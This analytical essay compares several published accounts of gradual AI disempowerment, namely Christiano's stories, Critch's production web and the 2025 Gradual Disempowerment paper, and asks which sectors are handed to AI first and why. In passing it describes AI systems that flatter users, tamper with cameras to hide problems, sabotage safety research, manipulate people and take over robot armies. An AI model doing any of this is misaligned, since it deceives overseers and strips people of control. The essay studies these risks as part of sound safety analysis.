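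A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* found it hard to tell whether "Gradual Disempowerment" questions that everyone would get loyal AI or argues that loyal AI wouldn't be enough. Replies from Kulveit and his coauthors suggest both. Kulveit expects AI to serve institutions rather than individuals, and the leader with the hundred-year deal could give up the future even with a loyal AI.

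On culture, Davidson argues that people with money decide what gets made because they pay for it. He also argues that people harmed by AI content will visibly do badly and lose status, and that others will copy those who are doing well. Kulveit replies that culture shapes the preferences that determine how people spend their money. Anonymous social media accounts run by people with almost no money can already influence what very rich people think.

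The reader who had objected to the comparison with kings was more hopeful about culture. French aristocrats read Voltaire, who attacked their privileges, partly because hardly anyone on their own side was as witty. AI could make witty writing easy to produce. Even if defenders of human interests paid for only 1 percent of all content, theirs might be about as entertaining as the rest, and people could then choose it because they liked what it stood for.

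Davidson also tried to make the best case for the paper, and found it more convincing than he expected. In his version, AI systems don't seek power but aren't quite loyal either. To compete, people have to use systems that give them a tiny benefit and divert more than 99 percent of the value to worthless ends. Honest AI would warn them, but customers prefer flattery, and AI companies stop offering systems that make them look bad. People adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing.

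He mainly doubts that AI would stay half-loyal for long. Millions of AI researchers, thinking more than 100 times as fast as people, would have years to work on the problem. Either they would fix it or they would be sabotaging the work, which would be the more familiar danger of AI that seeks power. This argument assumes that people can recognize a good solution when AI offers one, which was the difficulty in both of Christiano's stories.

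In the later *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026), Kulveit criticizes economists for assuming that AI will change the numbers in their models but not the basic structure of society. The criticism also applies to Davidson, whose argument depends on ownership and taxation continuing to work much as they do now. But it gives no reason to think that structural changes would favor AI over people.

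### No fixed sequence

The sequence of economy, culture and state is only the chapter order of "Gradual Disempowerment", and Kulveit and colleagues expect the three to drift at different rates. Even careful readers can mistake that order for a mechanism. Davidson said it had helped give him his idea of how the main argument worked, so he began with the economy, reasoning that people who stayed rich would probably keep control of culture as well. One of the paper's authors objected that he had treated the economy in isolation. That author was less worried about people missing out on a basic income than about the spread of the idea that it is good to give AI as much power as possible, as fast as possible.

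*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and calls culture the "entry point", because people use the values they get from culture to govern the economy and the state. Its main evidence is social media, where algorithms began selecting what people read years before any AI could run a company. This was an early handover, but only of the narrow job of choosing posts, and companies built the algorithms to make money, so it is hard to say that culture was handed to AI before the economy was. Millidge expects people to lose economic power fairly quickly but keep political power for longer, possibly long enough to secure a generous share of the wealth.

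The sequence may also differ between countries. Jedlička criticizes the paper for assuming a fairly uniform rollout of AI. He thinks the European Union's labor protections and welfare systems could help it absorb job losses, while China's government could control both the technology and what people hear about it. Kulveit and colleagues do consider countries that hold back on AI, but they fear that the countries whose people had lost the most influence would then have the strongest economies.

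Davidson argues that a gradual process gives people time to understand the problem and respond with AI's help. Jedlička expects them to respond even if nobody plans it. AI threatens the jobs of highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than the textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. Hollywood's writers demanded protection from AI in their 2023 strike. He complains that *Gradual Disempowerment* barely considers such a conflict because it assumes an automated security apparatus would keep any revolution in check.

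How much power protesters would have depends on whether most people lose their jobs before or after the government automates its soldiers and police. If the layoffs came first, a government facing mass protests would need the obedience of soldiers and police whose own families were out of work. If its forces were already automated, the protesters would have much less to bargain with.

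## How the four orders compare and what is said to drive them

The numbers in this table stand for the four steps of delegation: advice (1), execution under review (2), decision with a human veto (3) and decision with no working veto (4). Each cell shows the sector's place in the account's order, if it has one, and the furthest step the sector reaches.

| Sector | Proxies (2019) | Production web (2021) | Automated boom (2021) | Gradual disempowerment (2025) |
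|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | No position; 4 | First in 1a and 1c, after engineering in 1b; 4 | After the opening scene; 4 | No position; 4 |
| Engineering | Not a separate sector | First in 1b, after management in 1a and 1c; 4 | Opening scene; 4 | Part of the economy, no position; 4 |
| Finance | No position; 4 | After the web forms; 4 | Opening scene; 4 | Part of the economy, no position; 4 |
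| Culture | Not a separate sector | News sites in 1d only; 4 | Not a separate sector | No position; 4 |
| State administration | No position; 4 | Not handed over | After defense; 4 | No position; 4 |
| Policing | No position; 4 | Not handed over | After defense; 4 | No position; 4 |
| Defense | No position; 4 | Not handed over | Opening scene, starting at 1; 4 | No position, but rivalry favors an early start; 4 |

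Business comes first in every account that gives a sequence. It is first in all four of Critch's versions, and it appears with defense in the opening scene of Christiano's 2021 story. The other two accounts discuss business first but don't claim that it automates first.

Only the 2025 paper treats culture as a full sector. In the other accounts, it appears as a side effect, such as when advisers manipulate investors or news sites make automated companies look good. In Christiano's 2019 post, the state goes astray by following its own targets, and in Critch's stories, the companies outpace it. In the other two accounts, the state hands its own work to AI.

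The accounts disagree much less about scope. Nearly every sector that people hand over ends at step four, which is expected in stories about losing control, so the starting points are more informative. Critch's management software begins by recommending decisions, and Christiano's defense officials begin by taking advice on what to buy, so in both accounts people keep a veto at first.

AI development has no row of its own, although it appears in both 2021 accounts. In Christiano's opening scene, AI systems already design new AI systems and commission the computing clusters to train them. In Critch's fastest version, automated organizations are running their own AI research by day 90. Neither writer treats AI development as a sector whose place in the order might matter, but some of the clearest evidence from 2026 comes from it.

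### Measurable results

*What failure looks like* relies on measurability to explain the order more than the other accounts do. If measurability drives the order, finance and business would be handed to AI first and lawmaking last.

AI research is a useful test because it contains both kinds of work. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, accept that AI can write software for research, create datasets and improve a result when somebody has defined how to measure it. They then gave recent models the harder job of inventing a training technique as good as one that people had just published and the models had never seen. The human technique has an AI teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempts achieved only 15 percent of the human technique's gains.

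These results are early and involve only one human technique. But the models had a numerical target, so measurability can't be enough. Perhaps the cost of each attempt matters too. A program can try a thousand versions of an advertisement in an afternoon, while a thousand training experiments could be very expensive. That would put advertising ahead of research even if people could measure both equally well.

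Numbers that are easy to count can also make a handover look more successful than it is. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic makes the AI model Claude, so it wants the code to lead to better AI. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems and their risks, looked at AI progress rather than the amount of code in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

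*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing at roughly twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the speedup probably came from AI doing AI research. The two figures have different starting dates, so they don't measure the same change. Still, a company that judged its research by the amount of code it shipped would see a much larger speedup.

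### Competition

Competition is a major driver in three of the accounts, but it produces different orders. In Critch's story, companies compete with each other, so business is automated first. In Christiano's 2021 story, the United States also competes with China, and defense is automated alongside industry. Kulveit and colleagues think being first brings particular advantages in military technology, economic planning and diplomacy, which would give governments strong reasons to adopt AI early too.

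Competition therefore can't explain an order unless we also know who competes hardest and over what. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* mentions earlier policy research on this problem. Companies sometimes race to lower their safety standards, but they have also raced toward higher or middling ones, and the pattern probably varies by industry. A games company might gain customers by releasing software a month early, while an airline that released autopilot software early could lose customers after one crash.

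Competition between AI companies can weaken outside checks on them. Anthropic gave METR a great deal of access but kept the right to redact confidential information. To avoid helping other AI developers, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check much of the evidence behind them.

Stan (2026), in *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause*, reported in June that Anthropic also wanted a global mechanism for pausing AI development. At the time, Claude was writing 80 percent of the company's production code.

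### Speed

Speed is why companies in Critch's story abandon human-run banks and why drones in Christiano's story need software to manage them in battle. If speed drives the order, the first sectors handed to AI should be those where machines already deal with other machines.

Finance fits well. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues wrote that people had already delegated a small share of economic choices to software, such as those in trading, logistics and product recommendations. These all involve large numbers of small decisions. An online shop that showed 20 products to each of a million daily visitors would need about 3,500 people to choose them by hand, if each person spent five seconds per choice and worked eight hours a day.

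No shop would hire people to review each choice, so shops let software make those choices from the start. People keep control over the program and can change its rules or switch it off. Delegation can therefore reach step four for single decisions while the business as a whole stays at step three.

### Cheap copying

Only the 2025 paper treats the low price of copying a trained AI system as a separate driver. When copying is cheap, large occupations whose work is done on computers tend to be handed to AI earlier.

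An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose preparing software for an occupation costs $10 million, and each copy then costs $2,000 a year and replaces a salary of $60,000.

| What the company replaces | Upfront cost | Yearly saving | Time to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 office workers | $10 million | $5.8 million | 21 months |
| 10,000 office workers | $10 million | $580 million | 6 days |
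| 10,000 manual workers, each with a $100,000 robot | $1.01 billion | $580 million | 21 months |

On these figures, office work done by many people should be handed to AI early, and construction, factory work and police patrols later. Christiano's 2021 story has factories and construction in its first scene, so cheap copying can't explain why they appear that early. His robots must either be very cheap or do far more work than the people they replace.

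Copying also makes companionship a natural early sector. When Kulveit and colleagues published their paper in January 2025, dedicated AI romantic partners already existed, and a growing number of people described leading AI models as close friends. AI was also making stories, songs and pictures on a large scale. The best human work was often still better, but AI was cheaper and could tailor its work to each person.

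The same paper forecasts the opposite pattern of costs for public administration, where AI may be expensive to introduce and save money only later. A government with a tight budget might therefore adopt AI later than companies do, even if it has more to gain in the long run.

### Weak regulation

Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies to prefer AI because using it involves fewer rules than employing people, and because inspectors who are used to human workplaces may find AI systems too complex to check in the same way. By this reasoning, software, marketing and general office work would move to AI before medicine, banking and the courts.

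Legal work shows the difference within one profession. In January 2025, AI was already drafting contracts and analyzing legal documents, but the paper treated AI judges and AI-drafted laws as later possibilities. A client can use software to draft a contract without permission, but a court would usually need a change in the law before software could give the verdict. Regulation may explain the difference, but so may the potential for harm, since a bad verdict can do far more damage than a clumsy contract.

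In Critch's stories, countries loosen their regulations to attract companies that have already automated. Weak regulation therefore keeps automation going once the economy depends on it, but doesn't determine which sector is automated first.

### The cost of a mistake

None of the four accounts lists low harm from mistakes as a driver, although it would explain much of the order in which sectors are handed to AI. People might accept a bad song recommendation every day but not a wrongful conviction every week.

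Suppose a human review costs *r* and catches every mistake, and an uncaught mistake costs *C*. If the software makes a mistake with probability *p*, review saves *pC* on average, so it is worth paying for only while *p* is greater than *r/C*.

| Decision | Cost of review | Cost of a mistake | Review stops paying when the error rate falls below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending a song | $1 | $0.50 | It never pays |
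| Ordering from a supplier | $5 | $500 | 1% |
| Deciding a benefit claim | $20 | $20,000 | 0.1% |
| Sentencing a defendant | $500 | $5 million | 0.01% |

As software improves, people would stop reviewing songs first, then orders, then benefit claims, then court sentences. This sequence reflects how much each sector lets AI decide more than when it first uses AI. A court could use AI for research very early, because a judge can ignore bad advice, and still be the last institution to give up its veto. Christiano's 2021 story starts similarly, with AI advising the military during the first boom.

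The table assumes that whoever saves money by skipping the review also pays for the mistake. When a benefits office turns down a valid claim, the claimant may bear most of the cost. If the office paid only $2,000 of the $20,000, it would stop reviewing claims at an error rate of 1 percent, as early as the company ordering supplies would. Laws that make an office pay for its mistakes could therefore change its place in the order.

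### Using AI and letting it decide

Most adoption figures measure how much people use AI, which is weak evidence of who makes the decisions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) gives figures on both for Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The second figure puts most software engineering at step two, although the first alone might suggest step three or four.

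The 88 percent doesn't measure how much work people still did. If every change used to take an engineer a full day, and 88 percent of changes still do while the rest take no time, the same engineers can make only 1.14 times as many changes. If each change in that 88 percent instead takes one hour of an eight-hour day, they can make about nine times as many. The remaining 12 percent also need not be important, since they could include anything from fixing a comment to redesigning a training run.

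Google reported no significant acceleration in its AI progress. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed the new model's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment. In late November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term usually suggests AI that builds its own successors, but here it included AI that helps scientists design, train and debug them.

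Both statements may be accurate. AI could have become more useful between October and November, or it could have helped with many tasks without changing the overall rate much. The October report is better evidence about speed because it rests on a measured trend, whereas Kavukcuoglu was speaking in an interview.

Anthropic seems to be moving through the steps quickly. It describes people copying short pieces of code from chatbots between 2023 and 2025, then agents that edited whole files. By June 2026, agents could run code themselves and pass hours of work to other agents. An engineer who returns after several hours can still reject the result but hasn't seen most of the decisions behind it, which is close to step three. The company says AI can't yet build its successor by itself and might never do so.

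Other civilian sectors look different when use and decisions are set apart:

| Sector | What people used AI for | What AI decided |
|---|---|---|
| Software (2026) | Most production code at Google DeepMind, and 80% at Anthropic | Some changes without human steering, about 12% at Google DeepMind |
| Office and legal work (early 2025) | Drafting contracts and analyzing documents | Little, as long as people checked the drafts |
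| Finance (early 2025) | Trading | Individual trades, within rules set by people |
| Companionship and media (early 2025) | Conversation, stories, songs and pictures | What many people saw next, through recommendation algorithms |
| Public administration (early 2025) | Mostly a prospect in lawmaking and the courts | Mostly a prospect |

Which sector went first depends on what is measured. The software sector appears to lead in how much of the work AI does. Finance and media lead in letting software make decisions that nobody reviews one by one, and they reached that point with much simpler programs.

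Daily users and lines of code are poor measures of lost control for the same reason. Kulveit and colleagues suggest better ones, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, how much money AI spends without supervision, and AI's role in forming policy. If governments collected these figures regularly, they could see which sectors were handing decisions to AI.

### Does the order matter?

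Critch says the order matters little as long as competition eventually automates everything. The counterargument is that the order determines which institutions can still correct the others in the meantime. For example, courts with human judges could restrain automated companies, and companies with human staff could resist an automated government.

Kulveit and colleagues consider a related objection, that the economy, culture and the state might keep each other in check. They reply that the three systems can reinforce each other's problems and shift burdens onto each other. They also point out that people in each system have their own incentives to hand over influence, so one system can weaken without trouble spreading from another. That is a good reason to expect all three to weaken eventually, but not to expect them to weaken at the same time, and the paper allows for different rates. Any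 correction would have to happen after one system weakens and before the others do.

Suppose the state is the last sector handed to AI in an invented country. Companies lose their working veto over AI in year 4. By year 10, the country depends on those companies for food and most public revenue, so it can no longer shut them down. Humans run the ministries, courts and police throughout. People need two years to recognize the problem, and the government needs three more to pass and enforce a law. The law therefore takes effect in year 9, one year before a shutdown becomes impossible.

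Parliaments don't speed up when AI companies do, so if the companies' side of this process moves twice as fast after year 4, the country becomes dependent in year 7 and the law comes two years too late. At 1.3 times the speed, the low end of METR's range, dependence arrives about four and a half years after year 4 and the law is still slightly late. This is only an illustration, because METR estimated the pace of AI progress at one company, not how fast a country comes to depend on AI.

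The two years allowed for recognizing the problem may be too few. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapted from economists' simulations, wages rise as AI begins to replace human work and collapse shortly before the replacement is complete. Voters would therefore be getting raises while a new law could still help.

In Critch's stories, the state is the last sector handed to AI, and governments fail partly because officials can't follow what the companies are doing. Keeping officials in their jobs wouldn't solve that. Critch supports a proposal by Clark and Hadfield to create a market in regulation, with competition to develop rules and checks that keep pace with AI. If it worked, the state could keep its decisions in human hands without having to oversee everything at human speed. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with his claim that the timing of governments falling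 behind doesn't matter, because delaying it could give people time to act.

If the state goes first, the government automates tax collection, benefits, policing and the drafting of laws while companies still need people. Its tax software might have kept track of Critch's companies when they stopped using banks. People would also keep some influence over the government through their work. In the invented country from the section on "Gradual Disempowerment", 69 percent of tax revenue came from wages at the start, so a long general strike would soon empty the treasury.

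Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. A state that automated before companies did would no longer need the soldiers but would still need the workers. However, its automated police could make strikes hard to organize, and the workers would lose their influence once companies automated too.

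| | State last | State first |
|---|---|---|
| Where people still make the decisions | Ministries, courts and police | Companies, banks and newsrooms |
| How they can correct the other side | Laws, taxes and shutdown orders | Strikes, refusal to cooperate and exposure in the press |
| What undermines them early | Officials can't follow the companies | Automated police can prevent protest |
| When it becomes too late | When the country can't live without the companies | When the companies can operate without staff |

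Keeping people in either half of society gives them a chance to correct the other half, though neither sequence gives them much time. The scope of the early handovers also matters, because a state could take advice from AI early to understand the companies, but hand over its decisions late. This would count as both first and last in the table.

LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* suggests a way to slow a state-first sequence without banning AI from government. The US Congress would forbid certain kinds of AI in a list of protected government uses. The president could ask for an exception by describing the system, its safeguards, who may use it and for what, how people would oversee it and how officials could modify it. Congress could change the plan before voting, and any exception would cover only that deployment.

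This would require the executive branch to justify each important handover to people outside it. It would work only while members of Congress could judge the plans for themselves. If AI were their only way to tell whether the safeguards were adequate, Congress could keep voting without exercising much control. Congress would therefore have to automate its judgment later than the executive automated its work, so the order matters inside the state as well.

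Critch would still be right about the outcome if nobody managed to correct anything along the way. Once companies and government have both reached step four, it makes little difference which got there first. His claim is weakest in the years before that, when people still control one of the two. Those years are the only time when knowing the order could help them.

There might be hardly any years in which AI is widely used before people lose control. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano noted that his story assumes people use AI fairly widely across society. If AI improved fast enough, he expected the same basic problems to appear inside an AI laboratory instead. AI development would then be the sector that mattered most, and people might lose control of it while judges, police officers and most company managers were still doing their jobs themselves.

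## Why defense plays a small part in most of these accounts

*What failure looks like* uses the word "military", in one form or another, three times. Countries that slow AI down fall behind "economically and militarily". In a short paragraph near the end, militaries automate along with the police and the bureaucracy, and military leaders issue an order that has no effect. Christiano also lists a conflict between states among the shocks that could set off a wider collapse. He doesn't describe who buys the weapons, who plans the campaigns or how automated armies would fight each other.

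Kulveit and colleagues discuss the armed forces, police and intelligence services together in one subsection of their chapter on the state. They mainly consider how soldiers and police restrain their own government, and they give rivalry with other countries a single paragraph. In Critch's production web, the companies have some means of defending themselves, but no government hands its army to AI.

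### Armed companies and a separate war

Critch writes that people can't stop the automated factories partly because they are "well-defended". He doesn't explain who defends them or with what. In version 1c, where officials find that a shutdown would mean civil war, he doesn't describe the forces on either side.

He gives more detail in version 1d. At the start of the second year, one of the automated organizations arranges a deal with the leaders of every nuclear-armed country to abolish nuclear weapons. Lethal autonomous drones visit some leaders to pressure them to agree, and the public celebrates. Three of the organizations then begin covering the Earth with factories. They divide the planet into three sectors to avoid conflict, and each fortifies its own in case of a later war.

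Governments therefore don't hand over defense in this version. They give up their most powerful weapons, some of them under threat, while automated organizations build their own defenses.

Critch tells the story of a war separately, in the second part of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He calls it a "flash war". Two countries each develop AI to monitor foreign arsenals, such as nuclear missiles or fleets of autonomous weapons, and each hopes to deter the other from attacking. The story has two versions:

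- In 1a, each country's system retaliates automatically, with the aim of annihilating the enemy and its allies. One system malfunctions, and the war kills everyone.
- In 1b, people monitor the system's output, under public instructions to retaliate just as completely if they see an attack. One system malfunctions and misinforms its team, and the war kills everyone.

These versions delegate very different amounts to software, which makes a decision that nobody can veto in 1a but only gives people information in 1b. Critch thinks they share a more important cause, which is that both countries deter major threats by making major threats of their own.

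People might do better than the team in 1b. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm and reported it as one. Suppose each country's system has a 1 percent chance of raising a false alarm in any year. If the systems retaliate on their own, the chance of an accidental war within 50 years is about 63 percent. If people recognize nine out of ten false alarms, the chance falls to about 10 percent.

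Software that raised a tenth as many false alarms would cut the risk to a tenth. Critch accepts that more reliable detection would help, but some danger remains as long as each country is prepared to annihilate the other. He blames this partly on distrust and on the lack of any way to calm a crisis.

He also considers slower wars, which may be less likely to kill everyone because they leave more time for somebody to make peace. But he imagines a world war in which both sides reluctantly keep building deadlier robots to target each other's citizens and leaders, until nobody is left. This is the closest any of the four accounts comes to the killer robots of science fiction.

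### The argument over robot armies

In a comment on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman wrote that Christiano's wording would mislead readers into thinking that no robot armies seize control of the world. He argued that by the time of the failure, every capable army would be robotic. AI systems would control that military power or create their own, and people couldn't fight back even if they all united.

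Shulman's evidence was a Vox article in which Dylan Matthews described the first half of the post as a story of human irrelevance. In Matthews's account of the second half, society breaks down and persuasive machines go on giving advice that some people still follow. Matthews took "influence" to mean influence over other people, such as persuading investors to fund a startup. Shulman explained that the word referred to systems that tend to grow in power and numbers, as living things do. Such systems have a reason to fight people whenever fighting would bring them more power.

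Christiano agreed that Vox had made this mistake, and said the second half of his post "really is more like Terminator". He accepted that the word "influence" probably gave people the wrong idea. He counted control of the military as a central example of influence, but could see that readers wouldn't think of it. He still preferred the word to "power", which he thought was less specific and more likely to start a debate about what power is.

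He was less willing to put robot armies at the center of the story. In his view, failure would presumably happen before a robot army could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to fail than losing a clean war. He worried that stressing these earlier failures might make unity and stability look like a solution, when he thought they would only delay failure. But he saw a similar problem with stressing the robot army, since people would be in trouble with or without one.

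Shulman granted that AI systems could use other tools, and that they could act earlier because humanity isn't united. But he argued that AI would end up controlling the means of coercion either way, and that saying so would help people understand the outcome. He suspected that Christiano had focused so much on how society gets onto a bad path that he hadn't made clear where it leads. Christiano conceded this and called his phrase "lots of obvious destruction" an understatement, but he stood by his description of military leaders giving an order that has no effect.

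Christiano defended the first half on different grounds. The only problem in that half is that people specify the wrong goals, and he didn't think robot armies were a short-term concern there. Developers could probably build AI systems that avoid killing people, for example by training them to do things that look acceptable on video. The videos would still look fine when things had gone badly wrong, because the real problems would involve facts too complicated for people to understand. He worried that readers who pictured killer robots would think the main task was to stop AI from killing everyone, and would then accept solutions he considered totally inadequate.

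He also wanted to describe the last period, however brief, in which people could still act. He wrote that "the ship is so sailed" by the time robot armies are killing everyone.

Shulman wasn't satisfied with the answer about videos. Christiano had written about AI systems that tamper with cameras to make the world look good, and Shulman asked whether this tampering was supposed to come just before the robot armies. Christiano replied that, on balance, he expected people to avoid catastrophe. If they failed, he thought they would most likely still prevent the most obvious failures for a long time, because weaker AI systems could spot early hints of tampering. He agreed that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps within about a year.

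Shulman ended with a possibility in which armies play a larger role. AI systems might take over the United States and China, including their robot armies, while Japan's AI assistants and robot army stayed under human control. The world could then remain divided between states controlled by humans and states controlled by AI.

Vanessa Kosoy questioned whether armies mattered even in the second half of the post. She could easily imagine AI taking over mainly through persuasion and manipulation, with people doing most of any fighting.

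Shulman was right about the wording, since a journalist who read the post carefully enough to write about it missed the takeover. Christiano had a good reason to concentrate on the earlier period, but he could have done so without leaving out armies. If people have to act before AI controls the armed forces, they need to know when that will happen.

### Explanations the authors give, and others

Christiano states two reasons for keeping armed conflict in the background. The other explanations below are inferences from the texts.

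| Explanation | 2019 post | Production web | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story assumes peace | Stated | Inferred | Inferred |
| Robot armies would give readers the wrong idea | Stated | Doesn't fit | Inferred, but weak |
| The mechanism works through markets or human participation | Doesn't apply | Inferred, with strong support | Inferred, but explains only part |
| Real wars give too little feedback | Inferred | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
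| Rules keep people in command | No support | Doesn't fit | No support |

Christiano set his story in peacetime. He told Wei Dai, who had listed several other ways that AI could lead to disaster, that he wanted to show what failure looks like under "business as usual". Readers could then separate their doubts about whether there is any risk from doubts about things that would make it worse, such as war or very fast progress. If his story had needed a war, anyone who expected peace could have dismissed it.

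This explains why the stories have no wars better than it explains why they leave out armies, which also buy equipment, train and make plans in peacetime. Christiano's 2021 story has no war either, yet its defense officials are taking advice from AI in the opening scene. The production web also has no war between countries, so the same explanation could apply there, with the same weakness. Kulveit and colleagues assume no war but expect countries to compete for military advantage.

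Christiano told Shulman that the image of killer robots leads people to underestimate how hard it is to get AI systems to do what people want. He thought sensible people would find it hard to believe a story in which robots kill everyone, and would look for the earlier point at which everything got out of control. The Vox article shows the drawback of this approach.

The explanation doesn't fit Critch, who wrote about robots wiping out both sides in a world war and armed drones visiting heads of state. It might fit Kulveit and colleagues, who contrast their argument with the usual stories of sudden takeover. But they write about "increasingly capable autonomous military units", so they don't seem to have been avoiding the subject.

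The production web depends on competitive pressure to produce, and an army doesn't sell anything. A slow company can lose its customers to a faster one, but an army's slowness may not be tested until it fights another army. Critch comes close to giving this explanation at the end of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, where he lists wars and economies as two categories of process that could threaten humanity.

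Armies buy from companies that compete with each other. A missile factory could automate for the same reasons as a pump factory, and the army would then depend on a supplier it no longer understood. Critch's mechanism should therefore reach military procurement early, even if it reaches command much later.

The US military is also trying to create some of this pressure internally. In its January 2026 memo, the Department of War calls for small teams to compete and for "market dynamics" to help decide which AI projects get money. It also plans to review the funding of exercises and experiments that don't make meaningful use of AI. Project Agincourt, which issued the latest guidance on the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, even has a CEO, according to Vincent.

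"Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they need human participation. This is a poor explanation for the small part defense plays in the paper, since an army that needs thousands of willing soldiers is one of the best examples of that need. It does explain why the paper discusses soldiers who might refuse an order and hardly mentions generals, weapons purchases or wars.

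"Gradual Disempowerment" focuses on the economy, culture and the state because these seemed enough to show that a catastrophe was possible and how severe it could be. It notes that similar arguments could apply to overlapping areas, such as research and law. Defense falls within its chapter on the state, so separate treatment may have seemed unnecessary.

Christiano's 2019 argument is about goals that people can measure easily and soon, but wars are too rare to give armies much quick feedback. Suppose one air-defense system stops 80 percent of attacks and another stops 90 percent. An army would need to watch each system face about 200 attacks to have a good chance of telling which is better. If each faced ten real attacks a year, this would take 20 years. An online shop with a million visitors a day gets 200 visitors in about 17 seconds.

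A simulator could run the 200 attacks in an afternoon, but the results would be only as good as the simulator. Christiano built much of the military part of his 2021 story around this problem, which suggests that a lack of real feedback doesn't force a writer to leave armies out. The lack of feedback also can't explain why his 2019 list includes legislation, since the effects of a law can take years to appear and are hard to separate from those of other events.

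The Department of War thinks it already has good feedback. Its memo describes two decades of combat-tested data as an advantage that no other military can match. The department also wants more simulation, and soldiers' reactions to new AI tools within days instead of years. All this should help it learn whether software is useful in operations like those it has already carried out. The evidence is weaker for a war against an equally powerful country with its own AI, because the US hasn't fought one in the past two decades.

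No author suggests that defense plays a small part because rules will keep people in command. Human command doesn't prevent disaster in Critch's second flash war, where people decide to retaliate and everyone still dies. In Christiano's 2021 story, people are formally in charge of an army they can't understand.

Real rules could still slow the military down, but their future is uncertain. The Department of War memo sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not found in law. As worded, this could let the board waive an internal rule that a person must approve each strike, but not an act of Congress. The memo also calls for AI models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and directs officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. An AI company's own restrictions would then offer little protection, and the limits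 on military use would depend largely on what the law forbids.

Congress has begun to consider the question. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports a first step, but the panel's approval doesn't make the rules law. Any law would have to define the weapons it covers, and according to Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A narrow definition could leave out software that recommends targets to an officer who approves nearly all of them.

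Christiano himself said that peace and the killer-robot image explain much of why defense plays a small part in his 2019 post. In Critch's case, the most convincing explanation is the difference between markets and wars. The 2025 paper probably gives defense a small part because it divides society into three large systems and puts the army inside one of them.

### What the stories lose without armies

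Kulveit and colleagues give a strong argument for including defense. They expect rivalry between countries to encourage "early and aggressive AI adoption". If they are right, armies could automate well before courts or tax offices. They don't work out what would follow from armies automating that early.

Competition between countries could therefore weaken people's influence at home. Suppose a government replaces half its soldiers with drones because a neighboring country has done the same, with no plans to use them against its own people. Ten years later, another government inherits an army in which far fewer people could refuse an order to clear the streets. Even if nobody intended it, handing over defense early would have removed one of the restraints that Kulveit and colleagues consider important, perhaps while most people still had jobs and paid taxes.

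The missing armies also leave a gap in Critch's version 1c. Officials don't shut the companies down because it would mean civil war, but the course of that war would depend on how far the government had automated its own forces:

- Human soldiers might refuse to attack factories that feed and house their families. Their ability to refuse, which protects people from a brutal government, would here protect the companies.
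- Automated forces wouldn't have families to worry about, but they would need parts, repairs and software. If the companies in the production web supplied these, the government would be fighting its own suppliers.

A government could avoid the second problem by keeping a separate military supply chain. That would be expensive, and the separate factories would probably fall behind the production web. But it might leave the government able to shut the companies down, so it matters whether anyone builds it before the companies become indispensable. This decision doesn't come up in Critch's story because its governments never make choices about their armies.

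Christiano's 2021 story shows that a writer can include these choices fairly easily. In it, a frightened and fairly competent society keeps deploying AI because it fears military irrelevance. Without that fear, Christiano would have needed to give the society another reason to continue.

A story meant to show that a danger exists can reasonably leave out armies. An argument that people could lose control through companies and government offices alone needs fewer assumptions, and a reader can't dismiss it by saying that no sane country would automate its army.

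But the same choice makes the stories less useful for judging which sectors would be handed over first. A sector can be missing because the writer expects people to hand it over late, because the argument works without it, or because the writer wants to correct a popular image. The three accounts that give defense a small part contain little sign that their writers expected armies to automate late. Christiano told Shulman that control of the military was central to what he meant, and Kulveit and colleagues expect strong pressure to start early.

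### Are armed forces slower to delegate?

US officials say their military has been slow to adopt AI, and they are trying to change that. Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, has emphasized that the department historically used too little AI, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power*. He was arguing for rapid adoption, so he had a reason to stress the delay. The Department of War memo criticizes the use of AI models that are "months or years old" and orders officials to make the latest ones available within 30 days of their public release. It also starts a project to develop AI agents for managing battles and supporting decisions, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Decision support would be advice, the first step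 on the scale of delegation, but the memo doesn't specify how much the agents may decide during an attack.

In June 2026, President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). These orders are much better evidence of what leaders want than of what armed forces have handed over to AI. In October, the Pentagon announced a pilot program that will use AI to manage classification and the handling of sensitive information (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, 2026). Classification is closer to office work than to combat, so a military could hand over its paperwork about as early as a company does and still be slow to let AI choose targets.
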